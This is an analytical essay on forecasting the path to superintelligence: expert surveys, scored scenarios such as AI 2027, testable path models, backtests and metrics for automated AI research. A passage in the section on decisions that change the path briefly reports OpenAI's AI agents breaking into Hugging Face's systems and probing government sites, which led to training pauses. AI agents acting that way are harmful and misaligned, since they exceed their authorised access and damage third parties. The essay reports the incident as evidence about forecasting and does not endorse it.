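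The form of the question has a large effect too. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, and their combined answer was 17 years. It asked others how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

The expected date of HLMI has moved earlier in every round. A long run of such revisions would suggest that researchers keep underestimating progress, but three are too few to show this. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be equally likely to move a date earlier or later, so three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

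The latest round's sample is also less suitable than its size suggests. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they predate all the 2026 measurements of faster progress.

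### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

In 2023, survey respondents' forecasts put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2047 and full automation of labour at 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than HLMI.

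Sarma and colleagues say that part of the gap exists because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording rules this out, because both definitions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause, but they mention two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the labour question, respondents also had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for the automation of all jobs.

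Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But if most researchers had a settled view of the stages and how long each would take, a change of wording should not have moved the result by decades. Many seem more likely to have worked out a date on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans.

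The changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys also support this. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego from instructions. The expected dates for these tasks became only one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI became 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour 48 years earlier. Respondents could have had a good reason to shorten the later part of the path so much more than the early part, but the survey didn't ask about the stages in between, which might have revealed one.

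Researchers also made a poor prediction about the order of milestones. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. By 2026 AI was solving open research problems in mathematics. Those results may not meet the survey's exact wording, but they make it seem very unlikely that the mathematical milestones will come 20 years after the first bestseller.

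### Questions about the time between stages

AI Impacts comes closest to asking how long the last step to superintelligence will take. It asked respondents how likely AI would be to be vastly better than humans at all professions 2 years and 30 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 60% for 30 years.

If the yearly chance is constant between those two points, the probability that AI has reached this level passes 50% about 22 years after HLMI. That is much slower than in the simulations. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected the whole stretch from automated coding to superintelligence to take about one year, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected about two. Their end point covers only cognitive work, whereas "all professions" includes physical jobs, which may explain some of the difference.

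Two other questions in the survey concern acceleration:

- The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster 2 years after HLMI, and an 80% chance after 30 years.
- Asked whether AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, the median respondent said the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

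These medians are the same as in 2016, except that the 60% figure was then 50%. Researchers now expect HLMI much sooner, but their view of what would follow it has hardly changed, even though they have seen far more of how AI develops.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on a narrower question, whether the six years of progress from 2018 to 2024 could soon be repeated in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, while superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting many kinds of events, gave it 8%. The estimate rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the specialists were already at 20%. Conditional questions like this are useful for a path model because they show how much reaching one stage changes a forecaster's estimate for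 the next.

Other surveys date the stages separately. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 5.9% thought superintelligence did, and 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. At least four people must therefore have believed that AI could improve itself before AGI had arrived, whereas many theories of takeoff assume that AGI comes first.

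Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% of respondents thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough, while just over half thought AGI would. These shares suggest that many regard superintelligence as a separate scientific problem, but they don't show what interval any respondent expected between the two.

Where researchers work may affect how fast they expect the later stages to be. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unpublished results, but they may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. The split alone therefore doesn't show which group is better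 informed.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

One-off surveys make it hard to see how individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that questions many of the same people every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

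The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote these dates without the condition. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The experts' other answers imply that AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

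The institute can score forecasts that have no objective test by asking experts what the panel will agree on, but readers can easily misunderstand the answers. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, originally presented one result as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. After criticism from titotal, who had also criticised the AI 2027 model, the institute corrected the post to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. An expert could give that answer while being certain that the scenario will not happen, if they expect about a quarter of the panel to be mistaken.

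### Predictions from the past

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the early dates have passed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a collection of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and forecasts that had already failed looked much like newer ones. A date about 20 years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to attract interest and far enough away that few people will check the forecast.

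The collection has serious limits. It includes only predictions that were published and later found, which favours confident and surprising ones. Armstrong and Sotala had to turn vague statements into single years, and the forecasters meant different things by human-level AI. Predictions for dates after 2012 could not yet be tested. The study is therefore better evidence that expertise didn't lead to agreement than of how accurate experts' dates were.

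In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' expected wait for HLMI shrank much faster than time passed, rather than staying constant. It fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

### Forecasts of nearer milestones

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated long-term risks and predicted events only a few years away. Three of the AI questions were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a broad exam in academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Another was about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved in July 2025.

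The institute has since scored these forecasts. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters did worse. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Better reasoning in language models raised all these scores, so the four errors are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. But they show that a good forecasting record in other fields did not help people judge the pace of AI.

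The 2026 panel made a similar error over a much shorter period. On 20 April the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

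The experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months. That is one doubling every seven months, the average rate in METR's original study. At the more recent rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours over the same period.

The same experts expected a horizon of eight hours in 2030. Their two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take nearly three years, but because the medians come from separate questions, no single expert may have predicted that slowdown. The benchmark estimates that Naam compares with company records already put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about nine hours in 2026.

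Some forecasters have expected AI to improve faster than it did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey by the AI Digest that tracks the view of the future behind AI 2027. Respondents expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, but the best score was 81%. However, they predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Forecasters can therefore overestimate benchmark progress while underestimating AI's commercial value.

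Some forecasters publish hit rates instead of probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own predictions for the following year and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69. Without probabilities, nobody can judge that 48% hit rate, which would be excellent if each event had seemed 20% likely and poor if each had seemed 80% likely. A forum post, *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), also grades predictions without probabilities, in this case those of a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three main claims on track, one wrong and four that it can't yet settle. The essay's date for AGI was still a year away.

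### Two scenarios with a record

Scenarios usually contain more detail than surveys, so critics have more to check. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed.

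Some of the essay's dates were too late. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The essay's good reputation rests on readers' overall impressions, because nobody assigned probabilities to its claims beforehand. If other researchers who followed language models closely in 2021 would have written much the same story, his success is evidence for their shared view more than for his own method.

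The essay ended in 2026, before the stage at which AI would take over AI research. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about later years, but it did not appear until AI 2027, which has more numbers in it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most qualitative predictions were on track.

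The graders gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that figure by October, which took about six months instead of two, so its pace was roughly a third.

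The results varied widely:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- On SWE-bench Verified the scenario expected a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- The leading American companies were 0 to 2 months apart, while the scenario gave its leader an advantage of 3 to 9 months.
- AI's contribution to research was well behind, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that they had been unsure how to treat this change in the calculation.

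A forecast's grade can depend on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the forecasters' 2025 model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project defends its choice by arguing that most of the uncertainty lies in what AI can do with a given amount of compute. That is reasonable, but the graders were also the forecasters, so outsiders have reason to treat 65% and 75% as equally possible readings of the same evidence.

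The AI Futures Project then used the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would end about seven months sooner. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the project estimated a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

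### How much early success supports later predictions

Stretching the whole AI 2027 scenario by one factor assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will slow the later stages equally. But progress in 2025 came mainly from larger training runs, new training methods and human researchers. The later stages depend on AI speeding up AI research, and that speedup had barely begun when the graders scored the scenario.

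If AI made research 10% faster in 2025, a model with strong feedback and a model with none would differ by only about 10% in their predictions for that year. The graders' estimates of the pace ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the method of averaging, so a 10% difference would have been too small to detect. Both models would receive almost the same score, although one might predict superintelligence two years later and the other several decades later.

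A forecaster who gets the order and speed of the first stages right still deserves some credit over rivals who did not. For example, three models might start out equally plausible: slow progress, fast progress at a steady rate, and fast progress that later accelerates. If what happened in 2025 had a 10% chance under the slow model and a 60% chance under each of the others, the slow model's probability falls from 33% to 8%, and that of each fast model rises to 46%. The evidence makes acceleration more likely than before, but it doesn't help distinguish acceleration from steady fast progress.

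The tournament's superforecasters are in the same position as the slow model. Their low probabilities for the Olympiad gold are a good reason to distrust the pace they forecast for the next few years, but a weaker reason to think that AGI will quickly lead to superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing, as one would expect when the data fit several models.

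METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 provided the first evidence about the feedback itself. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. If half of all progress comes from larger training runs, as in the earlier example, making software research 1.9 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. On that assumption, Anthropic may have been slightly ahead of the scenario.

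The forecasters deserve only partial credit for this, because by August 2026 they had lowered their expectations so far that the November result surprised them. METR's evidence is also compatible with a much smaller multiplier. The later stages of AI 2027 depend on multipliers far outside the observed range.

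## What a testable model would need

Past forecasts have been tested only on the early part of the path, so a model of the later part has to make predictions that people can check as AI advances. There are two well-known arguments that nobody can make such predictions.

### Whether anyone can predict the path

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can know the future course of history, because it depends partly on scientific knowledge that people don't have yet. Anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery would already have made it. AI has depended on such discoveries. At the start of 2016, for example, nobody could have fully described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without inventing it.

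Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, similarly argued that people could not foresee events after the arrival of AI much smarter than themselves. In chess, for example, someone who could always predict a stronger player's next move could play that move and would be just as strong.

Both arguments are right that particular inventions and moves can't be predicted, but a path model predicts rates and outcomes. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about 91% of the available points, without predicting any moves. Chip engineers in 1975 could not have described the manufacturing methods of 2005, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Popper himself accepted that theories can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

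The rate of progress is easiest to predict when many small discoveries contribute to it, because a delay to one of them hardly matters. If superintelligence depends on a single breakthrough, past rates are little help in predicting when it will arrive. The reply to Vinge also assumes that people know the stronger mind's goal. They know that a chess program's goal is to win, but developers might use a very capable AI for something other than improving AI, and then its ability would not determine the pace of progress.

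Popper also distinguished trends from laws. A trend holds at a certain time and place, and it can end when the conditions it depends on change. Modellers who extend a trend should therefore state those conditions.

The true explanation may also be one that forecasters haven't considered. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, points out that weighing hypotheses against evidence works only if one of them is correct. It gives the example of large language models, whose rise observers failed to predict. Cotra reserved 10% of her probability for the chance that none of her six estimates was right. Anyone comparing rival path models could do the same, and raise that share if all the models fit new data badly.

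### Telling two curves apart

Early data may not show which model is right, even if the path is predictable in principle. Suppose one model has AI's time horizon doubling every four months. In a rival model the first doubling also takes four months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After t months, the number of doublings in the second model is:

doublings = ln(1 − t/40) / ln(0.9)

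| Months | Steady curve: doublings | Accelerating curve: doublings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | less than 0.1 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 36 | 9.0 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 10.0 | no finite value | – |

METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, is about 2.7 doublings wide. The two curves would therefore take two years to differ by that much. Sixteen months after that, the steady curve predicts a horizon about 1,000 times as long as at the start, while the accelerating curve predicts an infinite one.

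Testing more models would reduce the uncertainty. If METR tested nine models and the errors were independent, the interval for their average would be a third as wide as the interval for one model. In practice, the errors are correlated because the models attempt many of the same tasks, but some shared errors cancel out when researchers compare one model with the next.

Supporters of steady growth could also change their curve after seeing the data. A steady curve with a doubling time of 2.8 months instead of four would stay within about one doubling of the accelerating curve for the whole two years. Both sides would then claim the data supported them. To prevent this, modellers have to publish their numbers beforehand.

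Measuring how much AI helps with research might distinguish the models sooner. After one year, the accelerating curve is rising about 36% faster than the steady one. If AI's help is the reason, company records should show that help growing. But the measurement would have to be much more precise than METR's estimate for Anthropic, which put the pace at between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier one.

### The parts of the model

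The model first needs a scale that continues past human performance, where human working times and percentiles stop being useful. At that level, researchers could give successive AI systems the same budget and the same unsolved technical problems, then record how far each system improves on the best known result. This works for problems whose answers a computer or a laboratory can check, such as designing a faster algorithm or a better battery, but it works badly for strategy or management.

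Another scale with no human ceiling is the amount of compute that AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 14 metrics proposed for AI companies, governments and outside researchers. The paper also points out the metric's main weakness. The compute needed to score 50% on a test could fall each year while the best possible score stays at 75%. A model that tracked only compute would predict continued progress even though the best possible score was not rising.

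A testable model also needs separate measurements of compute, data, research labour and experiment time. These inputs usually grow together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If a company doubles its staff and its compute every year and progress is steady, no one can tell from its records how much of the progress came from each.

A company could separate the two with an experiment, by cutting the compute of randomly chosen research teams. Suppose that:

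research output = compute^γ × labour^(1−γ)

Halving a team's compute then multiplies its output by 0.5^γ, where γ is the weight on compute. The team would lose 16% of its output if γ is 0.25, and 29% if γ is 0.5. If its output fell by half, compute would be the only thing limiting it. Larger cuts would show whether compute matters more as it becomes scarce, which depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Estimates of σ from public data disagree completely.

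A testable model would need to measure experiment time separately, because extra chips don't shorten every experiment and the time needed to train each new model limits how quickly software can double.

The feedback term describes how much a gain in AI's ability adds to research. Trials that compare work with and without AI have become difficult because many developers no longer want to work without it. A company could avoid this problem by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others a model six months older. The difference in their results would measure how much the gain in capability adds to research.

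The model also needs limits, because otherwise a strong feedback term leads to infinite growth. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They also describe a view that hardware, data or missing theory could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI fully automates research. If users could switch each limit on and off in a simulation, they would see how much it affects the dates.

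### Decisions that change the path

All these inputs depend on decisions, which forecasts can influence. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a plan for the industry, because companies expected to fall behind if they did not keep up. Sarma and colleagues expect AI forecasts to have similar effects. Predictions of rapid progress can speed up development by attracting money and talent, but they can also lead to regulation, which slows it down.

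Incidents change decisions too. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

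At one doubling every four months, a two-week halt to all progress would mean losing about a tenth of a doubling, which is too little to detect in the data. A six-month halt would mean losing one and a half doublings. The actual loss depends on what stops. If a company stops training but its researchers keep developing better methods, it can recover some of the lost progress when training starts again. A model therefore needs to treat training, research and the use of AI agents separately here as well.

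A forecaster can handle such decisions by making conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a long pause, and that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by a certain date is 60% without a long pause and 20% with one. The overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. If the forecaster publishes all three inputs, readers can see how much of the uncertainty is technical and how much is political.

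Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because if the pause happens, nobody finds out whether 60% was a good estimate. *Hurdles of using forecasting* describes the same difficulty with warnings. A forecast of high risk may lead people to reduce the risk, and a forecast that assumed no action then can't be resolved. Forecasters could still be scored on the probability they gave the pause and on their predictions for any companies that did not pause.

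Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations, three of which concern how governments and other decision-makers should use forecasts:

- They should treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around one date.
- They should build the ability to adapt and agree on clear triggers for reassessing their plans.
- They should ask how the dates would change under different choices about investment, strategy or diplomacy.

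The suggested triggers include AI that completes multi-week software projects alone and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind later dates. Whether the second has been met depends heavily on definitions, because an AI may do most of the work in a project that people still direct. Sarma and colleagues also warn against responding automatically to such triggers. AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone led to a dramatic change in policy.

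### Backtests and registered forecasts

In a backtest, a modeller uses data only up to a past date to predict what came next. For example, they could use data up to the end of 2024 to predict time horizons, revenue and AI's contribution to research in 2025 and 2026. titotal ran a simple test of this kind by extending AI 2027's assumed curve backwards and comparing it with earlier data.

In a backtest, modellers already know the answer and can adjust their equations until they get it. An evaluator with access to unpublished company records could avoid this problem by running a finished model on records its developers have never seen, then publishing only the score.

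Forecasts that modellers register in advance are a stronger test. For each stage, the modeller would publish a probability for each date, the exact criteria for reaching the stage, and who will judge the result. AI companies' safety policies contain some possible milestones. Chan and colleagues quote an Anthropic threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. OpenAI has a threshold for AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Both thresholds would need more exact criteria before anyone could score a forecast about them.

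A few major milestones can't validate a model. Suppose one model correctly gives each of a set of independent events an 80% chance, while a rival gives each a 50% chance. It would typically take about 16 events before the results favoured the first model by 20 to 1. The AI Futures Project's ladder has only four milestones from automated coding to superintelligence. Modellers therefore need to make many smaller predictions along the way, such as next quarter's cost of reaching a fixed test score or the share of compute a company uses for AI agents.

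Forecast scores also need a baseline for comparison. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. *Hurdles of using forecasting* reports that experts scored 0.07 on forecasts of slow-changing political conditions 25 years ahead. That low score may not show skill, because if only 7% of those conditions changed, always predicting no change with certainty would also have scored 0.07.

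For AI, the natural comparison is a naive trend that continues the recent rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did not improve on METR's original trend in their 2026 forecast of time horizons. A complicated simulation should have to predict more accurately than such a trend before anyone trusts its predictions for later stages.

A naive trend can look better than it is if the important event is rare. Suppose a sudden acceleration has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is about a 67% chance that none happens in 20 years, and in that case a forecaster who said 0% every year would have a better record than one who correctly said 2%. Modellers should therefore test the mechanism behind a predicted acceleration as well as count the years without one.

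Independent replication can find errors before any forecast comes due. For the other five of their recommendations, Sarma and colleagues call for a wider range of methods, independent testing of influential models, continuous evaluation of AI capabilities, faster monitoring, and better records of AI's role in AI research. On testing, they propose that outsiders:

- replicate models such as Cotra's and vary the main assumptions;
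- build competing models with a different structure;
- look for plausible situations in which a forecast would fail; and
- keep a shared record of the values that each model assumes.

They also propose tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, to find out whose forecasts deserve more weight. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran such an experiment from 2021 to 2023. Progress on tests such as MATH was far faster than most forecasters had thought likely. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and superforecasters still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

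### What the COVID-19 Forecast Hub achieved

Epidemic forecasting provides an example of shared scoring. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, research teams submitted predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and the Hub stored them before anyone knew the results. By May 2022, it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

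Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models on 556,050 predictions of deaths across 79 weeks and 55 places. The comparison included a deliberately naive baseline, which assumed that deaths would stay at the latest weekly level. About a third of the models did no better than this baseline, despite their teams' serious efforts to model the epidemic. This would have been hard to tell from any one team's forecasts.

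Cramer and colleagues also found that errors were three to five times as large in forecasts 20 weeks ahead as in forecasts one week ahead. Path models of AI have to predict years ahead, so good results over the next quarter would be weak evidence that they predict the final stages accurately.

The Hub also combined the models into an ensemble, which was more accurate than any single model in it. The ensemble was more consistent too, because a model that did well in one place or period often did badly in another. From February 2021 the Hub ran a second ensemble that selected and weighted models by their past performance, as *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* describes. AI forecasters could combine their models in the same way, but they would gain much less if the models shared assumptions and data, and most current path models rely on compute trends and METR's measurements.

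Scoring should cover the stated uncertainty as well as the central forecast. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) noted in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* that forecasts from more than 100 models were easy to find, but little had been published on how reliable their uncertainty estimates were. Reliable estimates of uncertainty matter even more for AI, where a forecaster's range often covers decades. If half of all outcomes fall outside a modeller's 90% ranges, the ranges are far too narrow, even if the central forecasts are fairly good.

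Human behaviour complicated the forecasts much as pauses complicate forecasts of AI. The Hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most models depended on particular assumptions, and only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change. Forecasts could also influence the epidemic by changing what people and governments did.

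AI offers far fewer chances to check a model than the epidemic did. Weekly deaths in 55 places over 79 weeks give 4,345 results, though neighbouring places and weeks often move together. If forecasters predicted five measures for four leading AI companies every quarter, they would get 80 results a year, many of which would also move together. The epidemic also rose and fell several times during the evaluation, which tested the models at several turning points, but nobody has yet observed a complete passage from human-level AI to superintelligence.

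Modelling each company separately would still be a large improvement on what forecasters do now. Companies differ in staff, compute and use of AI, and a good model should explain why one improves faster than another.

### Metrics for the automation of AI research

The most useful new data would come from inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics are five kinds of experiment, two staff surveys, three records of daily work and four measures of how the company is organised. Several concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control what AI does in research. These matter mostly for safety, but a few of the others would help predict timing.

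A testable model would need data on how an AI company divides its compute between training, experiments, internal use of AI and service to customers. If AI is taking over research, internal use should grow. Comparing internal use with the compute that serves customers helps to separate automation from the company's general growth.

Another is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research and development / total research and development costs

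This share should rise as AI replaces people. But it also rises when a company pays for larger training runs or when chips become more expensive, so it means little without data on how compute is distributed.

Chan and colleagues also suggest using software to record how researchers divide their time. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and reviewing its work would be strong evidence of automation. The number of researchers is harder to interpret, because a company may keep hiring until almost everything is automated. While some tasks still need people, each person becomes more valuable.

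Most of these metrics measure automation that has already happened, which limits their use as warnings. Research may also speed up unevenly as automation increases, because automating the last few tasks can have the largest effect. If every task is essential, going from 90% to 95% automation could double the pace of research, although the metric would rise by only five percentage points.

Companies and forecasters should therefore decide beforehand what each result would mean. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the companies it discusses have not proposed any values of such metrics at which they would limit automation. Forecasters have a similar problem if they see a new figure before deciding what would support their predicted date. The table sets out in advance how to interpret nine kinds of evidence.

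| Measurement | What it would fix in the model | Result that would shorten estimates | Result that would lengthen them | Who holds or could collect the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research compute that runs AI agents, alongside the pace of progress | Strength of the feedback | Both rise together | The share rises but the pace doesn't | AI companies |
| Results of teams with the newest model and with an older one | How much a gain in capability adds to research | A gap that widens with each new model | A small or shrinking gap | AI companies, with outside evaluators |
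| Results of teams after cuts to their compute | How well labour replaces compute (σ) | Small losses even after large cuts | Losses in proportion to the cuts | AI companies |
| Compute needed for a fixed test score, alongside cumulative research effort | Returns to research (r) | Efficiency more than doubles for each doubling of effort | Efficiency less than doubles | AI companies, partly Epoch AI |
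| Expert verdicts on research that AI plans and completes alone | Time between automated coding and automated research | Success rises as fast as in coding | Success stays low while coding improves | METR, universities, AI companies |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Useful output of each AI researcher | Few defects even with little review | More defects as review decreases | AI companies |
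| Time needed to train and check a new model | Shortest possible doubling | It falls from months to weeks | It stays at several months | AI companies |
| Supply of chips, power and new data | When limits begin to matter | Supply keeps up with demand | Shortages delay planned training | Chipmakers, power companies, AI companies |
| Contests between AI systems on unsolved technical problems | The scale above human level | Each new system wins by more | The margins shrink | Outside evaluators |

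Measuring a single parameter, such as the returns to research (r), could change a forecast considerably. Suppose that superintelligence is ten doublings of software efficiency away, the first doubling takes two months and λ is 1. The ten doublings take about 12 months if r is 1.25 and about 49 months if r is 0.8. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they don't establish which value is right. If a forecaster thought the two values equally likely, a study result four times as likely under 1.25 as under 0.8 would raise the probability of 1.25 from 50% to 80%.

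Outsiders can collect some of this evidence. *Comprehension Audits* examines how human review has changed in leading open-source AI projects as their developers have used more AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups could also use public sources to estimate the number of researchers and the distribution of compute. These estimates would be less detailed than company records, but other researchers could check them.

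### Secrecy and outside evaluators

AI companies hold most of the data in the table and have reasons to keep it private. Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each metric is. Staff surveys about productivity reveal little to competitors, but surveys about AI's part in major decisions could expose a company's strategy. The capital share is moderately sensitive. The distribution of compute is one of the most useful metrics for modellers, but it is highly sensitive because it shows what resources a company has and how productively it uses them.

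Companies could report data without publishing all of it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. These totals would show whether AI agents were using more research compute, but would hide the differences between companies that modellers need for comparison. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies start using standard formats now so that they could later share the results securely with regulators or trusted evaluators.

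Companies' reports would need to be checked, because companies could understate automation to avoid government intervention, as Chan and colleagues point out, or exaggerate it to impress investors. They can also choose which results to publish.

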